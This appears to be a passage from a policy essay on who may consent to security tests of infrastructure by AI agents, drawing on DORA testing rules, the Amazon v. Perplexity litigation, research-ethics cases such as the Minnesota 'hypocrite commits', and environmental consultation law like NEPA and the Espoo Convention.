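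This lets a bank give permission without spoiling the test. It may work less well at a water plant. The European Commission acknowledges that tests on live systems can cause crashes, interrupted services and lost data. A night-shift worker who mistakes a test for a real attack might also shut down the pumps, so it could be safer to warn the shift beforehand and accept a less realistic result.

Banks run many of their systems on other companies' computers. If a test includes a supplier's systems, the bank must ensure that the supplier takes part, and the bank remains responsible for complying with the law. DORA separately requires contracts for critical or important functions to oblige the supplier to cooperate with these tests. The supplier agrees to this when it signs the contract, possibly years before anyone plans a test. The supplier's employees can also join the control team, according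 to the European Commission's *Article 1 Definitions* (2025).

The same supplier may serve a hospital that has nothing to do with the bank. Under DORA, if a test is likely to harm the supplier's service to customers the regulation doesn't cover, or the confidentiality of their data, the bank and the supplier can agree that the supplier will hire the tester itself for a pooled test covering several banks. The supplier knows its systems and has a commercial reason to protect the hospital. But DORA's article on testing gives the hospital no right to be told about the test or to object to it.

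The bank stays fully responsible for the test's effects, even after the authority certifies that everyone followed the rules. This gives the bank a good reason to be careful. It also means that the authority can approve a plan without being responsible for any damage, although its reputation would presumably suffer if the test went wrong.

DORA mostly spares small firms. It exempts microenterprises, and one of its recitals says that only a small percentage of financial firms should bear the cost. Most American water utilities would probably fall below any similar threshold, so a law modelled on DORA would cover the big city systems but not the small ones with the least security.

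### Amazon v. Perplexity

In an American case, Amazon objected to an AI agent that had its customers' permission. The agent is the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and it can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop as early as November 2024, according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar law, alleging that Perplexity had disguised its AI agent as an ordinary Chrome user. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes the complaint's comparison with a burglar whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that the login data belonged to its users and never reached its servers, as MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon’s data in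 US case* (2025) reports.

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that a platform could shut out a third party even though users had willingly shared their passwords, and that the third party's access was unauthorised if it continued after a letter telling it to stop.

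On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed this approach. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Comet's access, whatever its customers had agreed to. Her preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

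On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the customer's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Since Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, the judges concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's servers. They also concluded that the customer, rather than the assistant, had accessed them, because the statute concerns access by a person and the assistant is a tool.

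The judges were also reluctant to stretch a criminal statute against hacking. If Perplexity's access was a crime, customers who used the assistant might be criminals for helping. Kieran McCarthy, who had called the earlier ruling "shockingly poor", welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) but stressed that it was narrow. The court left *Power Ventures* in force, said that it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways.

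The ruling probably wouldn't help a company whose agent runs in its own data centre and contacts a utility directly. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools visit. That is good legal advice, but it wouldn't make a waterworks any safer, because a message that stops a pump is equally dangerous whether it comes from an AI company's server or from a customer's laptop following that server's instructions.

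Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, sees problems whichever side wins. If websites can ban agents at will, ordinary people may break the law without realising it. But Amazon had clearly said it did not want these visits, and operators need a right to refuse access to fend off attacks. Goldman expects them to claim more than they need. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which could leave customers with some of the legal risk.

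Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That weekend it had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The appeals court had decided only whether the temporary ban should stand, and the lawsuit itself appears to be pending still as of December 2026.

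Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A utility might want the same from agents that pay bills through its customer portal. But Amazon can afford engineers to recognise and block unwanted agents, while a small utility may never notice them.

### The US programme for private cyber operations

A US presidential memorandum issued in summer 2026 set up a programme that lets approved private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, the companies act under federal control and may conduct surveillance or cause effects on the groups' systems. A group is an acceptable target if intelligence agencies can't clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure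 people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. *AI-Cyber Operations* found nothing in the memorandum that excludes AI agents.

Criminals often work through machines hijacked from innocent owners, so an operation against a gang's server could end up on a hospital computer that the gang had taken over. The article warns of damage beyond the intended target, but it describes no rule requiring companies to notify these owners or ask their permission. The memorandum may contain such a rule that the article doesn't mention, and officials were still writing the detailed guidance when the article appeared. The article's own eight proposals include testing, logs, a way to shut agents down and reports to Congress, but not notice to the owners of hijacked machines.

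In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned computers in the United States and delete tools that hackers had left on them. The owners did not consent in advance, but they had some protection because a judge approved the plan and the FBI promised to notify them afterwards. An owner in another country would have less protection, since an American judge's permission doesn't necessarily make an entry lawful there.

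### Who can consent for whom

A water utility can permit tests of the systems it controls and include its suppliers' systems if their contracts allow it. It can't authorise an agent to enter the phone company's network on the way. A customer can probably let an agent use their own account, at least in the western United States and if the agent works like Comet, but can't authorise it to explore the rest of the utility's systems.

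A legislature can authorize testing even if the operator refuses. Japanese law let the country's institute test devices without asking their owners, and European law doesn't let banks opt out of a test. Both laws name who may do the testing and limit what it may involve. Without such a law, the EPA could not make it legal for an AI company to log in and test every small utility's control screens just by approving the tests. Congress would have to give the EPA that power, or the utilities would have to agree.

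A law that takes away a utility's right to refuse an AI agent should also specify who pays if the agent causes damage, such as stopping the pumps. DORA makes the bank responsible for damage because the bank hires the testers and helps to plan the test. It would be unfair to treat a small utility the same way if the government had sent an agent that the utility never asked for.

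## Research ethics and the people behind the systems

University researchers have to meet a stricter standard than the law. They usually need the informed consent of the people they study. At American universities, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on people, also has to review the plan first. But these rules were written with patients and prisoners in mind, so a study of computers can fall outside them even if it affects thousands of people.

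### From Belmont to Menlo

In 1972 the press exposed a study in which US government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress then set up a commission on research ethics, whose Belmont Report of 1979 is still the basis of American practice. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes the text as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means keeping harm low and weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it.

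Informed consent follows from respect for persons. Researchers must explain what they will do, what the risks are, and that people can withdraw at any time. People must understand the explanation and be free to refuse. But the commission let researchers withhold information if the study couldn't work otherwise, any hidden risks were minimal, and the researchers planned, where appropriate, to tell people afterwards what had happened.

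The developer of an AI agent can't tell a plant manager every step the agent will take, but can explain which machines it could reach, which actions the network would block and how badly things could go wrong. That seems enough for the manager to make a reasonable decision, much as a patient can agree to exploratory surgery.

A US Department of Homeland Security project produced the Menlo Report (2012) to apply the Belmont principles to research on networks and computers, according to *Ethics and Internet Measurements* (van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2017). The report keeps the three Belmont principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest. It also covers "secondary stakeholders", people who are not the subjects of a study but whom it could harm. If researchers test a phone company's network, a waterworks that depends on the network is a secondary stakeholder, and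 the people who drink the water may be too.

Menlo is guidance, though, and IRBs follow narrower federal regulations. These define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge (Duke University Health System, 2026). A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either through interaction or from identifiable private records.

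Whether a study needs review can depend on whether it is about a person. An agent that gets a reply from a pump controller has learned something about the controller. If the agent emails a plant worker to ask for a password, and researchers record whether the worker hands it over, they have arguably learned something about the worker. Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions* takes a broad view: collecting data by interacting with an individual for research counts even if the data isn't private. Other boards ask whether the study is about the person or the system they work on.

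Companies face even fewer restrictions. The federal rules mainly bind research that the government funds or that supports applications for drugs and medical devices, so an AI company that tests its own agents may not need any review. A university can also use results from an experiment it never reviewed. In 2012 Facebook altered the message feeds of more than 600,000 users to see whether this changed the emotional tone of what they wrote. University researchers helped with the analysis but did not go to their IRB, because Facebook had already collected the data. Van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij note that some critics called this "IRB laundering". An AI company could likewise share the logs of an agent's break-in with a university.

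### The Minnesota experiment

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's infrastructure, including most web servers and many industrial devices. Anyone can propose a change to it by emailing a patch, a short piece of code that maintainers review before accepting. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw past the reviewers by hiding it in a small, useful repair. They called such a patch a "hypocrite commit" (a commit is a change recorded in a project's code).

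Wu and Lu (2020) describe the procedure in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. A software tool searched the kernel for "immature vulnerabilities", places one condition short of a real flaw, such as a program using memory after releasing it. The researchers then looked for genuine minor bugs whose repair could supply the missing condition. They wrote three such repairs, each under five lines, along with three correct versions. They planned to email a flawed patch and wait for a maintainer to reply that it looked good. They would then immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and send the correct one.

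In August 2020 the researchers sent five patches from two Gmail accounts under false names. The programme committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the leading conference that had accepted the paper, later investigated the patches. According to its statement (IEEE S&P, 2021), three were flawed, one was valid and went into the kernel, and one was unrelated to the study and sent by accident. The kernel's developers accepted none of the flawed patches.

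Wu and Lu presented this as proof that their precautions had worked. But the committee found that the developers had rejected the flawed patches for various reasons, not necessarily because they saw the hidden flaws, and that the paper's account was ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Three patches were also too few to settle much. If none of three attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers had also analysed 138 earlier patches that introduced bugs by mistake. They probably learned more from that analysis, which did not require deceiving anyone.

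The researchers did not consult the IRB before sending the emails, because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. The conference's four reviewers liked the paper, and their scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. One committee member briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. People objected after the researchers posted the abstract on Twitter in November 2020. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues wrote to the conference that the developers had been human subjects and were already overburdened, and that members of the kernel's core team seemed never to have heard of the study.

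The conference chairs asked the researchers to go to the IRB only then, and the IRB decided that the work was not human-subjects research. This was about three months after the last email. The conference kept the paper, but its committee later called the late referral a mistake and concluded that the IRB had received too little detail about the experiment. Wu and Lu also refer to a letter of exemption, which is confusing because an exemption normally applies to low-risk research that involves human subjects.

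### The ban and the clean-up

In April 2021 Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, sent the kernel developers a faulty patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, assumed the experiment was still going on. Edge (2021) reports his reaction in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*. Kroah-Hartman wrote that the community "does not appreciate being experimented on" and told Pakki to find a different community. He prepared to undo 190 earlier contributions from the university, set aside 68 more for manual checks, and told maintainers to reject new contributions from the university by default.

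He was wrong about the patch, which came from a new bug-finding tool and had nothing to do with the earlier study. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, soon said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Machek (2021), a kernel developer, pointed out on the mailing list that the university had not deceived anyone in 2021 and wondered whether the developers owed it an apology too. Still, the mistake was easy to make after the 2020 study, because a maintainer who has received sabotage disguised as help can't easily tell an incompetent patch from a malicious one.

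The University of Minnesota suspended the research on 21 April. Three days later, the researchers apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021) for wasting maintainers' time without their knowledge or permission. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April so that they would not benefit from it and others would not copy the method.

The advisory board reported on 5 May, after its reviewers had rechecked 435 contributions linked to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing and 25 had already been fixed. The other 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group or, in one case, had been removed at the author's request. The board recommended that the university have an experienced developer check patches before submission. According to Neowin's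 *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*, the board also found that the researchers had broken the kernel's rules by using false identities, and that developers had caught or ignored every incorrect patch. The board took this as a sign that the review process works, but that seems generous, because a reviewer who ignores a patch hasn't detected anything.

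The experiment itself probably took maintainers a few hours, but the clean-up took far longer. At half an hour each, reviewing 435 contributions would take about 220 hours, and a reader commenting below LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for the work. Kroah-Hartman's mistake caused some of it, so it would be unfair to blame the researchers for all of the clean-up. Strangers were affected too. Guenter Roeck, another kernel developer, told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept small fixes from people he didn't know.

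### Would asking have spoiled the test?

The researchers' main defence was that asking maintainers for permission would have prompted them to look for flawed patches. This is a serious argument, and European banks keep live attack tests secret from their defenders for the same reason.

The researchers could have told only the project's leaders. In their withdrawal letter, Wu and Lu accept that they should have approached the leaders, who could have approved the goals and methods. The leaders would have acted like a bank's control team, although the comparison is imperfect because a bank employs its defenders. One reader of LWN's report pointed out that a senior manager approves fake phishing tests at work and that employees have usually agreed to such monitoring. Kernel maintainers come from many companies, and some are volunteers, so no leader can accept a test on their behalf as an employer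 could.

It might be better to ask maintainers whether they would agree to receive a flawed patch sometime in the next year. Those who said yes would know a test was coming but not when. The result would be less realistic, because they might be more careful than usual for the first few weeks and volunteers may differ from other reviewers. The conference committee suggested an experiment on a simulated open-source project, which would be safer still but would probably feel less like ordinary work.

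Debriefing, the other common reply, would have met one of Belmont's conditions for withholding information, and it takes researchers very little effort. Wu and Lu say they told maintainers about each flaw straight away and reported their findings to the community before submitting the paper, but the committee criticised the lack of a debriefing. A maintainer who receives an email correcting a bug doesn't learn from it that the sender is a researcher, that the name is false or that the exchange will appear in a paper. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports that Kroah-Hartman was unhappy to learn only afterwards that he had been "researched on".

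Michael Oakes, then the university's incoming interim head of research, agreed that the researchers should have sought permission, but he thought IRBs were the wrong bodies to oversee computer science and wanted the department to do it. The department might bring more of the technical knowledge that many researchers think IRBs lack, but it would be judging its own colleagues.

The conference set up an ethics committee that can reject papers whatever their technical merit, even if an IRB has approved the work. Authors who want to publish therefore have a reason to conduct their experiments ethically. But the committee sees a paper only after the experiment is over, and the threat of rejection does little to deter a company that doesn't plan to publish.

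The developers responded with the Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines*, which allow anyone to study public code and mailing lists. Researchers who want to experiment on developers, however, must fully disclose the experiment to each person involved and get their explicit agreement. Read strictly, this rules out a secret test even if the project's leaders approve it. The guidelines also discourage emailed surveys, because developers already get too much email, and recommend meeting them at events instead.

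### Encore's borrowed browsers

In the Minnesota study, the people who had not consented were at least reading the researchers' emails. Encore, a project that Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015, measured web censorship through the browsers of people who had no idea that anything was happening. The owner of an unrelated website added a short piece of code to a page, which made each visitor's browser request material from a site that might be censored and report whether the request succeeded. The researchers collected more than 140,000 measurements from 170 countries this way.

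The method works well because it uses ordinary people's connections in places where researchers have no equipment. But a government that monitors the internet would see a request for a forbidden site coming from the visitor's address. Burnett and Feamster later limited the tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers often contact anyway because so many web pages include their buttons and videos. That made the requests look much less suspicious, but the researchers learned less about other sites.

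IRBs at two universities declined to review Encore because they did not consider it human-subjects research, according to van der Ham and van Rijswijk-Deij. The researchers argued that the experiment was hard to explain to visitors and that asking for consent would not lower the risk. But if asked, someone in a country that punishes people for visiting banned sites could have chosen to close the page.

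SIGCOMM's programme committee accepted the paper but had a statement printed at the top. The committee wrote that it appreciated the technical contribution but endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments, and it called for ethical guidelines. This was an odd compromise, because readers got a clear warning but the researchers still got their publication and the visitors remained uninformed.

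Encore did have permission from the website owners who chose to install its code, but they could not accept a risk of police attention on their visitors' behalf. AI agents could raise the same problem if they work through other people's machines. If a company's agent uses a hospital's server to test a bank, the company may have the bank's permission, but the hospital's address will appear in the bank's alarms.

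### Permission from a gatekeeper

Medical researchers have had to consider who can accept a risk on behalf of others, because some treatments apply to a whole group. In a cluster randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole hospitals or villages either to get a new programme or to carry on as before. If a hospital changes how it cleans its wards, a patient can't easily opt out of the change.

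The Ottawa Statement (2012), by Charles Weijer, Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues, is the main set of ethical guidelines for these trials. It says that if a trial may substantially affect the interests of a group or organisation, researchers should consult its members about the design and get permission from any gatekeeper, such as a hospital director or village leader, who has legitimate authority to decide for it.

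A gatekeeper's permission does not replace the consent of individual participants. Weijer and colleagues reject the idea that a hospital director can give proxy consent for patients. An ethics committee can waive individual consent, but only if the research would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk.

This division of labour fits a waterworks fairly well. The manager can decide whether an agent may test the plant's computers, but shouldn't decide for an employee whether researchers may secretly study how that employee reacts to a fake emergency. Customers are harder to place because they would lose their water if the agent stopped a pump, but they are not participants under the Ottawa Statement's definition, since nobody is testing anything on them or collecting data about them. Consulting them, or at least the hospitals among them, seems more appropriate than asking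 each household to sign a consent form.

Relying on gatekeepers also keeps the number of permissions small. A trial with 40 hospitals needs 40 permissions, and a test of 40 utilities would need about the same number.

### Emergency research without consent

An unconscious patient can't consent, and a paramedic may have only minutes to act. Since 1996 a US Food and Drug Administration rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some emergency trials to proceed without consent. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also show that the study wouldn't be practicable if consent were required, and try to reach a relative in the time available.

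The rule also requires the researchers to consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, and to publicly disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts. Afterwards they must publish the results. An independent committee monitors the data, and the patient or a relative must be told about the trial as soon as feasible and can end the patient's participation. The community can't veto the trial, and the IRB decides what to do with the community's comments.

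Most people seem to accept this, though a sizeable minority does not. Neal Dickert and colleagues (2013) interviewed 61 patients and relatives from a trial of two seizure drugs that paramedics gave without consent. About four in five were glad to have been included, and nearly three-quarters found the lack of consent acceptable, while about one in six did not. The sample was small, and people angry about the trial may have been less willing to be interviewed. When researchers survey people they consult before such trials, most usually approve, but more are willing to be enrolled themselves than support the practice in principle.

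The form of consultation matters too. When Dickert and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,600 people consulted about the seizure trial, those who had taken part in discussions were more accepting than those who hadn't. This could mean that people approve once they understand a trial, or that researchers are persuasive in person. Neither survey shows how often objections changed a trial's design, which would be a better test of whether consultation gives anyone a say.

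There is also some evidence that the burden falls unevenly. William Feldman and colleagues (2018) reviewed trials under the rule and found that Black Americans made up about 29% of the patients enrolled, compared with about 17% of the population where the trials took place. The gap may partly reflect who suffers gunshot wounds or lives near a big trauma centre. Even so, a favourable survey of the general population can hide the views of those most likely to be enrolled.

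The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, shows how weak public notice can be. Paramedics gave it to badly injured patients in the 2000s, and people who objected could opt out by wearing a special bracelet. Hardly anyone expects to be in a car crash, so few people would think to request one. Despite earlier consultation, critics objected that some patients kept receiving the substitute in hospital. Real blood was available there, so this seemed to break the rule's requirement that existing treatment be unsatisfactory. About 13% of the PolyHeme group died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the other patients, a difference that could have been due to chance.

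### An operator is not a patient

Emergency treatment without consent is usually justified because the patient can't answer. That reason rarely applies to a utility, because its staff can be reached by phone and most tests can wait until working hours. The closest case is when an attacker is already inside an operator's network at night and nobody answers the phone. An AI agent might then be justified in removing the attacker's software, if doing nothing were clearly worse. An AI company that wants to measure its agent's skill can't use that argument, because the test mainly benefits the company.

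Public disclosure carries over better from medicine to infrastructure. An AI company could announce a programme of tests, describe the limits on its agents and later publish what the agents did, including any damage. Trade bodies could comment on the plan before testing started. Medical experience suggests that most small operators would miss the announcement, so disclosure would work better alongside direct permission than in place of it. An independent monitor with the power to stop the agent would also help, since plant workers can't be expected to notice a problem in time.

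Some of the reasons for protecting patients also don't apply to organisations. An organisation has no body to violate, and it can hire experts, sign contracts and demand compensation. Its director can approve a test without telling the security staff, whereas a patient who agrees to take a drug knows they have agreed. These differences make an operator's consent easier to get and make it reasonable to skip consent for a harmless probe.

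A patient who consents to research mostly accepts risks to their own body, but a waterworks that consents to a test accepts risks to other people's water supply. So a manager's approval isn't enough to make a dangerous test acceptable, and someone outside the plant should check the risk to customers. The employees and maintainers who have to respond to an agent have the same claim as anyone else in a study not to be deceived without good reason.

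The Belmont commission also warned against choosing subjects simply because they are easily available, as researchers had done with prisoners and poor hospital patients. Small utilities with exposed control screens are the easiest targets for an agent to practise on. If an AI company learns from these utilities, it should at least share the findings with them and give them some help with repairs.

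## Environmental impact consultation

Research ethics mainly protects the people whom a study is about. Environmental law also deals with the neighbours, who have no part in a project but may have to live with its smoke or noise. It usually does this through environmental impact assessment, which requires the authority to study a project's likely effects, publish the study and answer public comments before approving the project. The US Congress passed the first national law of this kind, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in 1969. More than 190 states and countries have since followed its example, according to *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025).

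### A railway in Utah

A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. They needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, and NEPA required the Board to assess the environmental effects first.

Agencies screen projects to decide how much study each one gets. NEPA requires a full environmental impact statement only for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment, such as the railway. Agencies make about 50,000 decisions a year under the Act, and Ruple, Pleune and Heiny estimate that 1% of them get a full statement. Most of the others fall under categorical exclusions, which are lists of routine activities, such as repairing a trail, that an agency has judged harmless in advance. When the impact is uncertain, the agency writes a shorter assessment and stops there if it finds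 no significant impact.

In June 2019 the Board gave public notice that it would prepare an environmental impact statement and asked people what it should cover. The draft, published in October 2020, compared three routes with building nothing. Under the rules of the time, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft, and the agency had to respond to the comments in the final version. The Board held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. The final statement, published in August 2021, was over 3,600 pages long. That December the Board approved the route that its staff expected to do the least damage, attached conditions and published its reasons.

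Eagle County, Colorado, which the oil trains would pass through, sued along with several environmental groups. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so they could not ask a court to stop the railway just because it was harmful. An opponent has to show that the agency skipped a step, overlooked an important effect or had no reasonable basis for its conclusions. Even an opponent who wins usually gets only another round of study, and the agency may then approve the project again.

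Eagle County won at first. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the Board should have looked harder at the extra oil drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast that the railway would cause. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in May 2025. Buffa, O’Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA* that the Board did not have to consider drilling or refining when it approved the railway.

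*Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives two grounds for the ruling. Courts must defer to an agency's choices about what to study, and the statute concerns "the proposed action" rather than other projects that may follow from it. The Court also confirmed that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent, and that a flawed study doesn't always suspend the approval.

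Someone who lives beside a Gulf Coast refinery can still write to the Board about the railway, but the Board can now reply that refineries are outside its responsibility. Whoever decides what to study therefore also decides who counts as affected.

### US law since 2023

Congress had already tightened the procedure in June 2023. Agencies now have two years and 150 pages for a full statement, or 300 pages if the project is extraordinarily complex. A shorter assessment gets one year and 75 pages. The applicant may write the study under the agency's supervision and may go to court if the agency misses the deadline. When an agency announces a full statement, it must ask the public for comments on alternatives and effects.

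Most of the detailed rules on consultation came from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office. In September 2023, while the council was revising those rules, the environmental law organisation Earthjustice (2023) and its allies told it that the public "wishes to participate in the process, not just be informed". The council strengthened some of the rules in 2024 but withdrew all of them after Donald Trump returned to office. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025 and was made final in January 2026.

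Each agency now follows its own procedures. In mid-2025 several of them, including the Interior Department, made it optional to publish a draft statement for comment. People can still comment when the agency announces the study, but there is no study to criticise yet. In its comments on the Interior Department's new procedures, Earthjustice also objected that the department can adopt categorical exclusions without public comment. This may be important, because by adopting an exclusion the department decides in advance that it need not inform the public about a whole class of projects. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the SPEED Act, that would set a 150-day limit for lawsuits over environmental reviews.

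### Delay and influence

Critics of NEPA complain mainly about delay. The White House council found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a "powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects".

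The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, examined appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the average case ended more than four years after the agency finished its review. Ten organisations brought roughly a third of the cases. The institute concludes that a few well-funded groups use the courts to hold up projects that will go ahead anyway. That seems partly right, though people who live near a project can rarely afford a lawsuit and may be glad that somebody else brings one.

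Defenders reply that lawsuits are rare. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed 1,499 court cases over 13 years and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions went to court. This average is a bit misleading, because most of those decisions are routine. There were about 115 cases a year, but agencies write only about 500 full statements a year. If even half of the cases concerned full statements, more than one in ten would face a lawsuit. Agencies that expect to be sued also have a reason to write statements as long as 3,600 pages.

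Factors other than the review itself may be the main cause of delay. Ruple and colleagues studied more than 41,000 decisions by the US Forest Service and found that simpler reviews often did not lead to faster decisions. They blamed limited budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the demands of other laws, none of which a page limit addresses.

Stava and colleagues examined 108 full environmental impact statements from a 22-year period and found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. Agencies mostly adjusted the options they were considering or their plans for limiting damage. They seldom switched to a different preferred option, though the study's abstract gives inconsistent figures for how often they did: 11% in one place and 21 of 104 statements, or 20%, in another.

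These figures rely on agencies' own explanations, and an agency has some reason to credit the public generously, because a record of having listened helps in court. A change to a damage plan could also be anything from moving a bridge to putting up a sign. On the other hand, the study can't count improvements that an agency made before publishing the draft, knowing it would have to defend it.

Research on federal regulations points to a similar limit. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* found that agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. So consultation seems fairly good at improving the details of a project but poor at stopping one. It would probably help a utility that wants an AI agent to leave one fragile controller alone, but probably not one that wants no test at all.

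### The Espoo Convention

A project near a border can harm people who have no vote in the country that approves it. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires governments to consult their neighbours in such cases. It has 45 Parties, mostly in Europe, according to UN Today's *When decisions cross borders*. The United States signed but never ratified it.

A government has to notify its neighbours if a project is on the Convention's list and is likely to cause significant adverse effects across a border. The list includes nuclear power stations, oil refineries, large dams and motorways. Two governments can also agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed, after considering its size, its location and the kind of harm it could do.

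The government must send the notice as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The notice has to describe the project, include any available information about its effects abroad, explain what kind of decision the government will take, and set a reasonable time for a reply. The neighbour then says whether it wants to take part. If it declines or doesn't answer, the government can carry on without it.

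If the neighbour accepts, it receives the assessment. This must cover the expected harm, ways to reduce it, gaps in what the experts know, and reasonable alternatives, possibly including not building the project. It should also include a summary for non-specialists where appropriate. People in the affected area must get an opportunity to comment equivalent to the one given to the host country's public. The two governments discuss alternatives and ways to limit the damage. The host government makes the final decision, but must take due account of the comments and send the neighbour its reasons.

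Governments often disagree about whether a project needed a notice. A government that thinks it should have received one can demand information and talks. If these fail, either side can ask a commission of three experts whether the project is likely to cause harm. Romania did this in 2004 over a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging in the Danube delta. The experts agreed with Romania in July 2006, about two years after Ukraine opened the canal. A standing Implementation Committee also looks into complaints that a country has broken the rules, but its findings go to a meeting of all the Parties for endorsement. An international court or tribunal can settle a dispute only if both countries accept its jurisdiction.

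### Hinkley Point C

On 19 March 2013 the British government approved two nuclear reactors at Hinkley Point, on the coast of Somerset. According to a minister's account in the Irish parliament's record (Oireachtas, 2018), Britain had told Irish officials about its plans but sent no formal notice under the Convention to Ireland or any other country beforehand, because its own screening had found that significant effects on another European country were unlikely.

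Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reached a different conclusion about the same plant. In *Hinkley Point C*, it modelled a severe accident and found that radioactive caesium could settle over most of Austria, roughly 1,000 kilometres away, at about 1,000 becquerels per square metre, above the 650 at which Austria takes measures to protect its farming. The agency recommended that the British assessment include a worst case of this kind.

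Both sides could have had their facts right. Suppose each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of a severe release in any year. Over 60 years, the chance of a severe release from either reactor would be about one in 8,000. Serious harm to Austria would then be very unlikely, and Britain would be correct on a literal reading of the treaty. But most people would want to be told before a neighbour accepted a one-in-8,000 chance of contaminated farmland on their behalf.

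The Implementation Committee sided with the neighbours in 2016, reasoning that nobody could rule out significant harm abroad after a major accident. It cited the Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the practical application of the Espoo Convention* (2003), which favours notification even when the likelihood of such harm is low. In June 2017 the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a related treaty on public participation, criticised Britain's treatment of the German public on similar grounds. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* quotes that committee's view that authorities must consider "the magnitude of the effects if an accident would indeed occur", however small the risk.

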